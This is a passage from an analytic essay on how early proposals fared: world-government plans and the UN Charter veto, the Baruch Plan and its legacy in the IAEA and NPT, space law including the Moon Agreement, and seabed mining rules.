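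Hickerson's question was probably the hardest for the federalists to answer. They could say nobody was sacrificing sovereignty. J. William Fulbright, then a congressman, had argued in 1943 that sovereignty belonged to the people, who already delegated parts of it to cities, states and the federal government and could delegate a little more to prevent war. Some countries were willing in principle. The French constitution of 1946 and the Italian one of 1948 both accepted limits on sovereignty for the sake of peace, provided other states did the same. But a universal federation depended on the United States and the Soviet Union, which had the most freedom of action to lose.

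### What happened to the idea among scholars

Two of the best-known critics of world government doubted that it would bring peace even if states agreed to it. *Why a World State Is Unnecessary* (Korab-Karpowicz, 2018) sets out their arguments. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr wrote in 1949 that people obey laws mainly because their community accepts them as just, and that a treaty cannot create such a community. The political scientist Hans Morgenthau cited a count of 278 wars between 1480 and 1941, 28% of them civil wars, as evidence that a common government doesn't stop people from fighting. According to Craig, both men had concluded by about 1960 that nuclear weapons made a world state logically necessary, but neither could say how to get one.

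The subject then largely dropped out of serious discussion until after the Cold War, when scholars began writing about "global governance" instead. Thomas Weiss traced the change in a 2009 article, *What Happened to the Idea of World Government*. He defines global governance as collective efforts to deal with worldwide problems that individual states cannot handle alone. It can include treaties, agencies and informal cooperation, and it leaves states sovereign.

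In a passage that Korab-Karpowicz quotes, Weiss describes global governance as a bridge to a world federal government, which he considers "both necessary and possible". In the informal essay *The End of Global Governance*, Kelly (2010), a teacher, takes Weiss to be urging scholars to return to studying world government. Korab-Karpowicz disagrees with Weiss and thinks the proper end point is a society of sovereign states organised through the United Nations.

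In the 1940s, many of the leading advocates of world government were scientists and writers, and large numbers of ordinary citizens supported them. The recent debate is more systematic but takes place mostly among social scientists. Although scholarly interest has revived, there is little sign that governments are closer to acting on the idea.

### The plan that governments adopted

Work on the UN Charter began inside the US government. Within three weeks of the United States entering the war in December 1941, President Roosevelt set up an advisory committee on postwar foreign policy under Secretary of State Cordell Hull and his deputy, Sumner Welles. According to Lopez-Claros and colleagues, the committee's early work had much in common with the federalists' plans. Until October 1943, the members concentrated on an organisation with a legislature whose laws would bind member states. They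 also discussed a bill of rights to protect citizens in case the legislature tried to extend its powers.

Several things then pushed the drafters towards a weaker design. Welles, a strong advocate of the federal approach, left the State Department. At a Moscow conference that October, Soviet officials showed more interest in the war than in world order, and seemed willing to accept a security organisation only if the great powers had a veto. The Senate, which had kept the United States out of the League in 1920, also worried the drafters. That autumn it voted 85 to 5 for a new organisation that would respect the "sovereign equality" of states. Once the drafters gave up on a world legislature, they also dropped the bill of rights.

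The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China worked on the draft of the UN Charter at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington, from August to October 1944. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the broad outlines at Yalta in February 1945. Delegates to a larger conference met in San Francisco from April and signed the Charter in June.

Critics had identified the main weaknesses well before that. In October 1944, Clark argued in a full page of the *New York Times* that giving every country one vote in the General Assembly would guarantee the Assembly's weakness, because the great powers would never let Luxembourg or Panama have an equal say over war and peace. He also warned that the veto would let any one of the five leading powers paralyse the organisation. The governments that wrote the Charter therefore had a reasoned alternative available and chose not to adopt it.

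Delegates to the Paris peace conference discussed the League of Nations' founding document for only ten days in February 1919, mostly in the evenings after other business. Work on the UN Charter took more than three years. If hasty drafting were the main cause of entrenchment, we would expect the League's rules to have outlasted the Charter, but the League collapsed and the Charter is still in force.

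### The veto and the conference that never met

The Security Council has five permanent members: the United States, Russia (originally the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Each can block a Council decision on any matter of substance by voting against it. Each can also stop any amendment to the Charter, because an amendment needs ratification by two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five.

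Cord Meyer, who attended the San Francisco conference with the US delegation and later became the first president of United World Federalists, explained that the veto let a permanent member break every principle in the Charter and still keep its seat. A permanent member could also prevent the Council from even investigating a dispute between other countries, and could permanently block reform of the rules that let it do these things.

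Others shared Meyer's objection. The Chinese foreign minister offered to give up his country's veto if the other powers gave up theirs, and several Latin American countries opposed the veto altogether. Australia had similar concerns and won a concession, Article 109, which provides for a general conference to review the Charter. Two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call the conference, so no single power can block it. But all five permanent members must ratify any changes it recommends.

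As of 2020, UN members had never held a conference to review the Charter, though federalists had pushed for one. A 1948 House resolution asked the US president to call one. *Proposals for United Nations Charter Revision*, which two international federalist organisations drew up after meetings in 1953 and 1954, asked every government to instruct its UN representatives to vote for turning the UN into a federation. Governments had little reason to hold the conference while any one of the Security Council's five permanent members could block any changes it proposed.

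There is a strong case that the veto is entrenched. The Charter's drafters assumed that the wartime allies would keep cooperating, but within a few years they were enemies. Lopez-Claros and colleagues, who want to reform the UN, count only two interventions under its collective security system, in Korea in 1950 and after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, against more than 200 armed conflicts since the UN was founded. The amendment rule also makes the veto almost impossible to remove without the consent of the countries that hold it.

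There is a reasonable argument for keeping some protection for the great powers. Without the veto, the Soviet Union and the US Senate might never have accepted the Charter, and a Council that could order force against a nuclear power might start the war it was meant to prevent. This argument is less convincing as an explanation of why the veto has lasted, because the amendment rule would protect it even if every other member came to think it harmful.

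The rest of the Charter has been easier to change. In 1965, for example, an amendment enlarged the Security Council from 11 to 15 members. All five permanent members ratified it, and it did not affect their vetoes.

At San Francisco, the great powers deliberately made the veto hard to remove, to protect their own position, whereas people who worry about early proposals usually imagine a draft becoming fixed by accident. The great powers could not plan for how quickly the world would change. They signed the Charter about six weeks before Hiroshima, and by October the Dublin conference was already calling it "behind the times".

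Baratta describes a way around the amendment rule. A review conference could declare that a new charter would take effect once a large majority of states had ratified it, including perhaps three or four of the five permanent members. In 1787 the Philadelphia convention similarly set the threshold for ratification at nine of the thirteen states, although the existing rules required all thirteen. But a great power that stayed out would keep its nuclear weapons, and the new organisation would have no peaceful way to make it obey.

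### What survived from the plans

Some parts of the rejected plans reached the Charter. It left out the State Department's bill of rights, but delegates at San Francisco included several provisions on human rights, which led to two binding human rights treaties in 1966. The New Commonwealth Society, a British group with Churchill as its president, had campaigned in the 1930s for an international police force. Lopez-Claros and colleagues trace Article 43 to the society's proposals. The article is a weaker version of them. Members promise to make armed forces available to the Security Council, but each country must first negotiate an agreement about which forces to provide, and the veto still applies to their use.

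Sorted by the five outcomes, and leaving aside the federalists' influence on European integration, the plans come out as follows:

| Plan | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Streit's union of democracies | Debated and dropped | Members of Congress introduced a resolution for an Atlantic union in 1949, but no union followed |
| Reves's *The Anatomy of Peace* | Debated and dropped | Congress considered the general idea of world law, though Reves had supplied no detailed institutions to adopt |
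| The 1949 resolution for a world federation | Debated and dropped | It had hearings but never became US policy |
| The Chicago constitution | Forgotten | No government took it up |
| Clark and Sohn's revised Charter | Forgotten | It influenced later scholars, but no government adopted any recognisable part of it |
| The State Department's early federal design | Partial survival | Human rights provisions reached the Charter without the legislature or the bill of rights |
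| The international police force | Partial survival | Article 43 contains a weaker version |
| The UN Charter | Adopted and later revised | States have amended it, but the veto within it is entrenched |

Specialists still read the Chicago constitution and Clark and Sohn's book, so both count as forgotten only in the sense defined earlier. The table covers some of the best-known plans of the period, so it doesn't show how often world-government proposals in general were adopted.

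The table leaves out similarities that the evidence doesn't support counting as survivals, such as weighted voting. Clark wanted it, and the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund use it. But governments agreed on those two institutions in July 1944, fourteen years before Clark and Sohn's book, and lenders had their own reasons to give more votes to countries that put in more money.

World federalists seem to have had little to do with the constitutional clauses that limit sovereignty, though these clauses look like a federalist success. Baratta looked into who drafted them in various countries and could identify hardly any of the drafters as world federalists. He thinks most were responding to the threat of invasion or internal disorder. The one exception he found was Joe Heydecker, president of a world-state league in Munich, who apparently influenced the article of West Germany's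 1949 constitution that lets the country transfer sovereign powers to international institutions.

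## What became of the Baruch Plan?

The Baruch Plan was an American proposal of June 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. An international authority would have run every activity that could lead to an atomic bomb, and the United States would eventually have given up the bombs it had. In *A forerunner of the NPT?*, written forty years later, Goldschmidt, who had advised the French delegation in the negotiations, calls the idea behind the plan "an embryo of world government".

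Unlike most of the federalists' plans, which had no government support, the Baruch Plan was the official policy of the only country with nuclear weapons, but it still failed.

### From Bohr to Acheson and Lilienthal

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) trace seven main proposals between July 1944 and June 1946. They studied the episode for lessons about later technologies, including AI.

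The Danish physicist Niels Bohr made the first proposal a year before the first atomic bomb test. In a memorandum for President Roosevelt, he warned of a postwar arms race. He wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating. He called for a complete exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but he gave no details about inspection, raw materials or the disposal of weapons. Bohr met Roosevelt in August 1944 and left thinking he had made an impact. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the meeting mainly led Roosevelt to think Bohr might be a security risk.

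In September 1944, two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, appealed more to American self-interest. They told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not monopolise the raw materials. They therefore suggested sharing the science with everyone, keeping military and manufacturing details secret, and having an international organisation carry out inspections.

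Bush added a timetable in November 1945, three months after Hiroshima. A UN agency would first spread scientific information. UN inspectors would then start work while countries gradually exchanged information about their raw materials and plants, and finally their most secret practical knowledge. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end.

In December, the State Department officials Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky loosened Bush's sequence so that countries could begin one stage before finishing the previous one. Secretary of State James Byrnes took their version to a conference in Moscow but left out key passages on the stages. This upset President Truman, and Byrnes later had to restore them. Byrnes had also kept some powerful, sceptical members of Congress out of the policymaking, and they worked against him. Stalin still agreed at the conference to a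 UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly set up in January 1946.

Byrnes then asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to lead a committee on what the United States should propose there. Consultants did most of the drafting. They included David Lilienthal, who had run a large federal power agency, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. Their March 1946 report, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, was the most detailed American plan. It rejected the assumption in Bush's and the State Department's plans that inspection would be enough.

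### How the Atomic Development Authority would have worked

A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make explosives for bombs. If governments owned such plants, inspectors would have to work out what each government intended, and a government could throw them out once it was ready to build weapons. Acheson's committee endorsed the consultants' reasoning and, in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (reproduced by Famous Trials), found "little hope" of security in an organisation that rested on a commitment to outlaw the use of atomic energy for war.

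The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments altogether. A new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's supply of uranium and thorium and do all the mining, refining and production of bomb-usable material. Countries could still run power stations and do medical or scientific research, using fuel from the Authority and under its inspection. The Authority would also research atomic explosives, so that its staff would know at least as much as anyone trying to cheat.

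This would have made inspection much simpler. Because only the Authority could lawfully have run a dangerous plant, an inspector who found a government running one would not have needed to ask what it was for. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the UN, said in his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), that a plant in anyone else's hands would be "an unambiguous danger signal".

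The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so no single power would hold them all if the system broke down. But each host country would have a plant it could seize. Baruch estimated that a country that did so might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The system could therefore give other countries warning, but it couldn't guarantee that nobody would build a bomb.

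The United States would have handed over its know-how first, then its plants, then its bomb-usable material, and finally its weapons laboratories and finished bombs. Goldschmidt thought the process could have taken years.

The drafters also got some of the science wrong. They expected the Authority to "denature" fuel so that nobody could use it in a weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this isn't technically possible, though people at the time believed it was. If governments had adopted the plan, they would have distributed fuel on a false assumption, which is the kind of mistake people worry about entrenching. Baruch partly addressed this in his speech. He warned that the public had overestimated denaturing, and he wanted the Authority to keep revising its list of dangerous activities as scientists learned more. Nobody can know whether the Authority's members would have agreed on the changes.

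### What Baruch changed

In March 1946, Truman appointed Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch kept the Authority but changed other parts of the plan.

Baruch gave private industry a larger role by leaving mining and refining to companies, under the Authority's supervision. His main additions, though, concerned punishment. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which according to Zaidi and Dafoe could include atomic attack. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) says this automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. Baruch also wanted to stop permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect a violator. The Soviet Union had insisted on having that veto.

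Several prominent Americans thought the fight over the veto was pointless. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation at the UN would collapse whatever the voting rules were. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace added that the other countries would then be free to act, and even to declare war, without the Council's permission. If they were right, Baruch had antagonised the Soviet Union for little benefit. He had also told the American public that the veto clause was essential, so it was hard for him to drop it.

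The order of the plan's steps was a more serious problem. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Baruch insisted on surveying Soviet uranium first, while the United States would give up little until much later. After the survey, the United States could walk away with the information. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Wallace compared the plan to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium resources and the state of its research, and had to show both before the Americans decided whether to keep playing.

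Baruch may not deserve all the blame for this. Goldschmidt points out that the Acheson–Lilienthal report called for the same early inventory of uranium, which would have brought foreign staff into the Soviet Union long before the United States gave up any weapons. Softer terms on punishment and the veto would not have solved that problem.

### The Soviet reply and the vote

Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. The mainstream American press liked it, according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, but delegates were already complaining in private that the veto clause was "unrealistic".

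Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning atomic weapons. Countries would destroy their existing bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each would pass its own laws to punish violations. The Security Council would keep its veto. Only the United States had bombs, so it would have had to disarm first and then trust the Soviet government to police itself.

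Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. The United States was sending its soldiers home and counted on the bomb to offset the large Soviet army in Europe. The Soviet Union counted on keeping the locations of its factories secret to protect them from an American atomic attack.

The Soviet position shifted that autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables from Stalin's papers. In October, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, complained to his superiors that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and seemed to oppose any kind of verification. In November, Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, suggested calling for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved two days later. These bodies would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union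 had a veto.

The commission's technical experts agreed that control was feasible. Its diplomats looked for compromises on how much the Authority would manage, on the stages and on the veto, but found none. Baruch, with Truman's backing, then forced a vote. On 30 December 1946, ten of the twelve members voted for a report containing the principles of his plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Since the report went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, everyone understood the abstentions as a rejection. Baruch promptly resigned.

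A history by OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947. From March to September, Western diplomats and their advisers still worked out the details of an agency that they knew the Soviet Union would refuse to join. They spent many sessions on whether the agency should own uranium still in the ground, and decided that the state would own it until it was mined. Gromyko rejected the result in August as a threat to national sovereignty, as the Greymouth Evening Star's *Russia Rejects Atomic Energy Control Plan* (1947) reported. In May 1948, after more than 200 meetings, the commission announced that it had reached an impasse.

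Meanwhile, governments had been making other plans. In July 1946, Congress passed a law that cut the United States off from nuclear cooperation with other countries, including Britain. The first Soviet reactor started up less than a week before the December vote. In January 1947, Britain secretly decided to build its own bomb.

### Whether a different offer could have succeeded

Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning it had so many causes that removing one probably would not have saved the plan.

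Some of these causes would affect almost any agreement to limit weapons. Any agreement carried out in stages favours one side for a while, and the two governments disagreed about how large each advantage was. Inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed Soviet military sites. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that gave the Americans enough information without Soviet leaders seeing it as a threat to their survival.

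Neither government wanted an agreement badly enough to accept these risks. Many American officials valued the bomb as a deterrent and a source of diplomatic power, and expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually estimated that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build one, but it took four. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb in August 1945, and didn't seem to fear an arms race. Disputes over Poland, Germany and Iran, and the discovery of Soviet spies, made each side less willing to trust the other.

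Zaidi and Dafoe therefore doubt that better policymaking would have rescued the plan. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military strength on both sides or leaders who were much more worried about a nuclear arms race.

They also warn that this is a single case, and that one large shock might have changed the outcome. They would rather learn from how the people involved formed beliefs and made decisions than from the failure itself. This warning is compatible with the claim that failure was overdetermined if the shock had to be very large. They cite an example from the historian Vladislav Zubok, in which Stalin dies in the autumn of 1945 and more accommodating successors take over.

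All seven proposals depended on the same two governments reaching an agreement, so counting them as seven separate failures would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

Goldschmidt is more optimistic about what the two sides could have achieved. In June 1947, Gromyko offered a second plan to accompany his treaty banning the bomb. An international commission with its own inspectors would check mines, plants and stocks, and investigate suspected violations, while governments kept ownership. Goldschmidt wrote to colleagues the next day that this was a new Soviet concession. He later thought that such a treaty, if every country had joined, could probably have slowed the arms race considerably or even prevented it. The United States had only about two dozen bombs in mid-1948, too few to hide a significant number.

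He is probably right that disarmament would have been easier to verify then than at any time since, but it is much harder to believe that Stalin would have complied. According to the Wilson Center's reading of the cables, Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, but this doesn't mean they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. A reasoned alternative to the Baruch Plan also helped them deny the United States any political advantage from its monopoly. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb.

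A treaty might still have restrained other countries, though Britain had already made its decision by the time Gromyko spoke. It would also have required the United States to accept national ownership with inspection, which the Acheson–Lilienthal report had rejected as unsafe.

### What the support of a government achieved

Bohr's proposal had no official sponsor, and it harmed his reputation more than it affected policy. Once the American government took up international control, the idea was clearly not ignored. It got a UN commission, press coverage, ten votes and two years of work by diplomats and scientists.

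But the government's support was weaker than it looked. Truman was attracted to international control early in 1946 but lost interest by the middle of the year, having decided that concessions would not work against an aggressive Soviet foreign policy. He also refused any agreement to give up American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch and his team preferred no deal to a compromise, because they expected the United States to dominate in atomic weapons for decades. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda by then. American officials wanted to make sure the Soviet Union got the blame.

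Some of the strongest official support for international control came from people with little to lose. Stimson made his best-known appeal for it in September 1945, just before he retired. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he may have seen the appeal as a legacy that carried little personal risk.

American sponsorship also made the plan less attractive to the Soviet Union, whose consent it most needed. The United States and its allies dominated the UN, and Skobel'tsyn predicted that any international control organisation would in reality probably be American. A proposal from a neutral country might have aroused less suspicion, but only the United States could offer to give up American bombs.

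The states usually ratify constitutional amendments that Congress approves, partly because members of Congress have a good idea of what the states will accept. American approval of the Baruch Plan did not similarly indicate what the Soviet Union would accept. When a plan needs the agreement of rivals, one government's endorsement is therefore weak evidence that the plan will succeed, even if that government is the most powerful in the world.

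### What reappeared later

By the definitions used here, the Baruch Plan was debated and dropped, unless enough of it reappeared later to count as partial survival.

There was far less interest in international control after the Soviet Union rejected the plan, according to a lecture by Nuclear Policy 101 (2021). The next major American initiative was President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953. He proposed an international agency that would promote nuclear technology in farming, medicine and power generation while protecting people from the spread of nuclear weapons (University of Vienna, *The IAEA's Early History*). Seventy states signed the agency's founding statute in October 1956 (Bechhoefer and Stein, *Atoms for Peace*, 1957), and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work the following year.

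The IAEA started with very little to do. Governments had intended it to keep a store of nuclear fuel, which might have given it a small part of the role proposed for the Baruch Plan's Authority, but the store did not materialise. Fischer, an IAEA official from 1957, writes that for several years the agency had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard". Safeguards are the inspections and accounts that check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The United States or a European agency applied them to some of the fuel that countries traded, and the rest had none.

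The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 gave the IAEA a much larger job. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA safeguards. Countries that had already tested weapons promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and not to share weapons technology.

| | Western plan of 1946–47 | Soviet proposals of 1946–47 | IAEA and NPT |
|---|---|---|---|
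| Dangerous plants | The international agency owns and runs them | Governments own and run them | Governments own and run them |
| Inspection | Anywhere, including searches for secret sites | Regular visits to nuclear facilities, and special investigations | Mainly declared sites, with wider access where a state agrees |
| Punishment | No veto to protect violators | Security Council keeps its veto | Security Council keeps its veto |
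| Existing bombs | The United States gives them up last | Destroyed within three months | States that had already tested weapons keep them |

The system that governments finally adopted looks more like the Soviet counter-proposal than the Baruch Plan, except in its treatment of existing bombs. Goldschmidt stresses how closely the 1947 Soviet proposal resembled the NPT, and Gromyko was present the day the treaty was signed in 1968. But similar terms don't prove that the negotiators in the 1960s worked from the earlier text. Governments that wanted to control their own industries would probably have favored national ownership and limited inspection anyway.

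The influence of each proposal on the next is clear up to 1947. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* traces Bush and Conant's thinking through the Acheson–Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan. Baruch offered the other delegates copies of the report, and the Western plan of 1947 elaborated his principles.

After that, the evidence is thinner. University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA* begins with the scientists who called for international control in 1944 and moves on to Eisenhower's speech. It establishes the order of events, but not that Eisenhower's advisers borrowed from the earlier plans. Some people did work on both the failed plan and the IAEA, including Goldschmidt, who advised on the plan and later chaired the agency's board.

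The strongest evidence that part of the plan survived is international inspection to keep nuclear energy peaceful. The UN resolution that created the commission in January 1946 had called for "effective safeguards by way of inspection", and the IAEA calls its inspections "safeguards" too. But Bush and Conant had suggested inspection in 1944, and by 1947 even the Soviet Union was proposing a version of it. Inspection survived after nearly everyone had come to accept it, while the ideas that set the American plan apart, international ownership of dangerous plants and punishment without a veto, did not survive. "Partial survival" is therefore a fair description of the 1944–46 proposals taken together, but a generous one of the Baruch Plan.

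The Baruch Plan was not the source of the NPT's division between countries that may have nuclear weapons and countries that may not. Goldschmidt finds the first example of such a division in the peace treaties of February 1947, which required Italy, Romania and three other defeated countries to renounce atomic weapons but did not require this of the victors.

In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, proposed that only multinational facilities should enrich uranium or separate plutonium, the two main ways of making bomb material. Governments did not agree, but in 2019 the IAEA opened a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose usual supply fails. ElBaradei's proposal closely resembles the consultants' idea of 1946, but he may have arrived at it independently, because the NPT had left everyone facing the same problem. As Carl Robichaud explains in Asterisk, a country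 can obey the treaty while running its own enrichment plants and come "a screw's turn from assembling a weapon".

The rules that governments did adopt were weak at first but grew stronger. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporting countries listed the equipment they would sell only under safeguards. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, the IAEA wrote a stricter agreement that gives inspectors more access. About 140 states have accepted it, but it remains voluntary.

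## Which rules written in advance did take hold?

The Baruch Plan failed, so no one found out how well its rules would have lasted. Early rules did come into force in four other fields: outer space, the deep seabed, human embryo research, and recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms.

These cases are well known largely because somebody adopted the rules, so they can't show how often early proposals are adopted or entrenched. They do show which forecasts each rule was based on and what people did when those forecasts failed.

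### Outer space: a ban that lasted and a treaty few joined

In December 1963, the UN General Assembly declared that no country could claim territory in space. The Soviet Union and the United States had by then put a few people into orbit and crashed a few probes into the Moon, but nobody had landed a working probe there. A treaty soon made the declaration's principles binding. Both texts appear in the collection of space law published by UNOOSA, the UN's space office.

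The General Assembly endorsed the text of the Outer Space Treaty in December 1966, and states began signing it on 27 January 1967, according to Orbital Radar's *Space Policy & Regulation*. The US Senate consented unanimously in April, and the treaty took effect on 10 October, according to Defense Daily. People first walked on the Moon less than two years later.

Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans countries from appropriating space or celestial bodies "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means" (text published by the FAA). Its drafters feared that the superpowers would race to claim the Moon as European empires had raced to claim land. They also feared nuclear weapons in orbit, which Article IV forbids. In 1967 neither superpower could be sure of reaching the Moon first, so each had a reason to give up claims that its rival might otherwise have made.

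The ban has held up well. Orbital Radar, an unofficial site, lists 118 parties to the treaty, and none of them has claimed any part of the Moon. The closest thing to a challenge came in 1976, when a group of equatorial countries claimed the stretches of geostationary orbit above them. Satellites in that orbit stay over the same point on the equator, which makes the orbit valuable for communications. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* includes a March 2024 declaration in which Colombia reaffirms that its segment of the orbit is part of Colombia. Other countries still put satellites there without asking permission.

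The treaty seems to have lasted mainly because states still want what it gives them and have so far given up very little to keep it. Its amendment rule probably doesn't explain its long life, since an amendment takes effect, for the states that accept it, once a majority of the parties have done so. Any party can also leave on a year's notice, and none has.

Mining could change that. Article II doesn't settle whether a company that mines lunar ice owns it. The question hardly mattered in 1967, and the Moon Agreement of 1979 was an attempt to answer it before it became important. NTI's *Moon Agreement* traces the agreement to a Soviet initiative. By 1979, American astronauts and Soviet probes had brought lunar rock back to Earth, but nobody could mine the Moon, and the most recent mission to collect samples had flown three years earlier.

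Countries that joined the Moon Agreement accepted that the Moon's resources are the "common heritage of mankind". They also promised to set up an international regime for exploiting them once this was about to become feasible. The regime would share the benefits, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that had contributed to exploration.

The Moon Agreement needed only five ratifications to take effect, but it did not receive the fifth until June 1984. The five countries were Chile, the Philippines, Uruguay, the Netherlands and Austria. The United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* now lists 17 parties, not including the United States, Russia or China. India, which landed a probe on the Moon in 2023, signed the agreement in 1982 but has never ratified it.

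Saudi Arabia gave notice in January 2023 that it would leave the Moon Agreement, less than six months after signing the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles for lunar exploration. Its withdrawal took effect a year later. According to McGill University's *The Moon Agreement*, no state had previously withdrawn from any of the five UN space treaties.

The Moon Agreement is formally adopted and in force, but the countries best able to do what it governs never agreed to it, as with the Treaty of Tordesillas outside Spain and Portugal. It failed even though it dealt with the same places as the Outer Space Treaty and came out of the same UN committee. The difference is probably best explained by what the leading space powers had to give up. In 1967 they gave up territorial claims they had no way to defend, whereas the 1979 agreement would have taken some of the return on investments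 that only they were likely to make. The L5 Society, an American group that hoped people would settle in space, campaigned against US ratification on roughly those grounds.

Since then, governments that want space mining have built on the older treaty. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own the resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Countries that sign the 2020 Artemis Accords affirm that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. The accords are not binding, but they have spread much faster than the Moon Agreement. Behind the Black's *Botswana to sign the Artemis Accords* cites a NASA announcement that Ireland would become the 65th signatory in May 2026.

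Supporters of this reading compare mining in space to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch even though nobody owns the sea. Finnigan (2023) adds that governments with mining companies dislike a "top-down" international regime, which could take years to negotiate and would discourage investment. On this view, national practice can gradually become customary law, which binds states because they have come to accept a common practice as obligatory.

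The fishing comparison is imperfect because fish move around and a second boat can usually follow the first, while the most useful lunar ice probably lies in a limited number of craters near the poles. A company that sets up equipment in one of these craters may keep everyone else out for decades, which would look to its competitors a lot like appropriation "by means of use". A UN working group is drafting principles on the subject, with a target date of 2027.

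Both sides say they accept Article II, but they disagree about what it covers. The rule is short and rather vague, and it has survived a change in technology partly because each side can read its own answer into it. Its survival is therefore little evidence of how well it will settle a real dispute over a crater.

### The deep seabed: rules for an industry that didn't arrive

On 1 November 1967, three weeks after the Outer Space Treaty took effect, Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, asked the General Assembly to put the deep ocean floor under international control. He began his morning speech, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), by quoting an American congressman who had called the idea "premature" and asked "why the rush?"

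Pardo argued that technology was about to open the ocean floor and that existing law encouraged whoever got there first to keep it. He expected a scramble for the seabed bigger than the nineteenth-century scramble for Africa and Asia, with military bases as well as mines. He thought the oceans would go to the two or three countries with the right equipment.

Much of his case rested on manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps on the ocean floor that also contain nickel, copper and cobalt. He took his figures from a 1965 book by John Mero, an American mining engineer. Mero estimated that the Pacific nodules held enough copper to last 6,000 years at the 1960 rate of use, compared with 40 years for known reserves on land. The nickel would last 150,000 years, compared with 100 on land. Mining, shipping and processing a ton of nodules would cost about $28.50, and the metal in it would be worth between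 $40 and $100.

Pardo considered only what might become commercial within a decade, and he described mining the deep ocean floor as "imminent". He told the delegates that a prototype mining submersible for depths of 4,000 metres was already under construction and that vessels able to work below 7,000 metres would be in service within two years. He also forecast colonies of "aquanauts" living nearly 500 metres down by 1975 and fish farmers using dolphins as sheepdogs.

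Nearly all of this was wrong. Companies ran trials in the 1970s, but Alberts and Alegría report in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that commercial seabed mining has still not begun anywhere. Mines on land kept supplying the world with copper after Pardo's forty years had passed. He also repeated a claim that nodules were forming faster than the world was using several of their metals. A nodule grows by a few millimetres in a million years, so a mined field will not grow back on a human timescale.

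The proposal still did well. The General Assembly set up a committee of 35 countries to study it, and in December 1970 adopted a Declaration of Principles that made the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind. *Arvid Pardo* finds that the declaration reflects Pardo's proposal. A conference on the law of the sea opened in 1973 and took nine years to agree on a convention.

The Chicago constitution of 1948 is faintly connected to the law of the sea convention through Elisabeth Mann Borgese, the widow of Giuseppe Antonio Borgese. She was planning a project on the law of the sea when Pardo gave his speech, and hoped the project would bring the constitution's ideals into practical politics. She later published Pardo's collected speeches for the delegates to use. But Pardo had prepared his proposal without her, so this personal connection is not good evidence that the Chicago draft influenced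 the convention.

Part XI of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention contained detailed rules for seabed mining. An International Seabed Authority would issue contracts and have its own mining company, the Enterprise. A company applying for a site had to survey an area large enough for two mines, and the Authority would keep half of it for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Mining companies could be made to sell their technology to the Enterprise. Part XI also limited seabed production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

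Negotiators had worked out production limits and compulsory technology sales for an industry that had neither commercial production nor commercial technology. The United States voted against the convention and refused to sign it, and most other industrial countries stayed out because of Part XI. By then Pardo himself was disappointed. In the mid-1970s he had argued for the creation of a system to manage the whole ocean beyond national waters, "not of a seabed agency", which he had come to think was too narrow.

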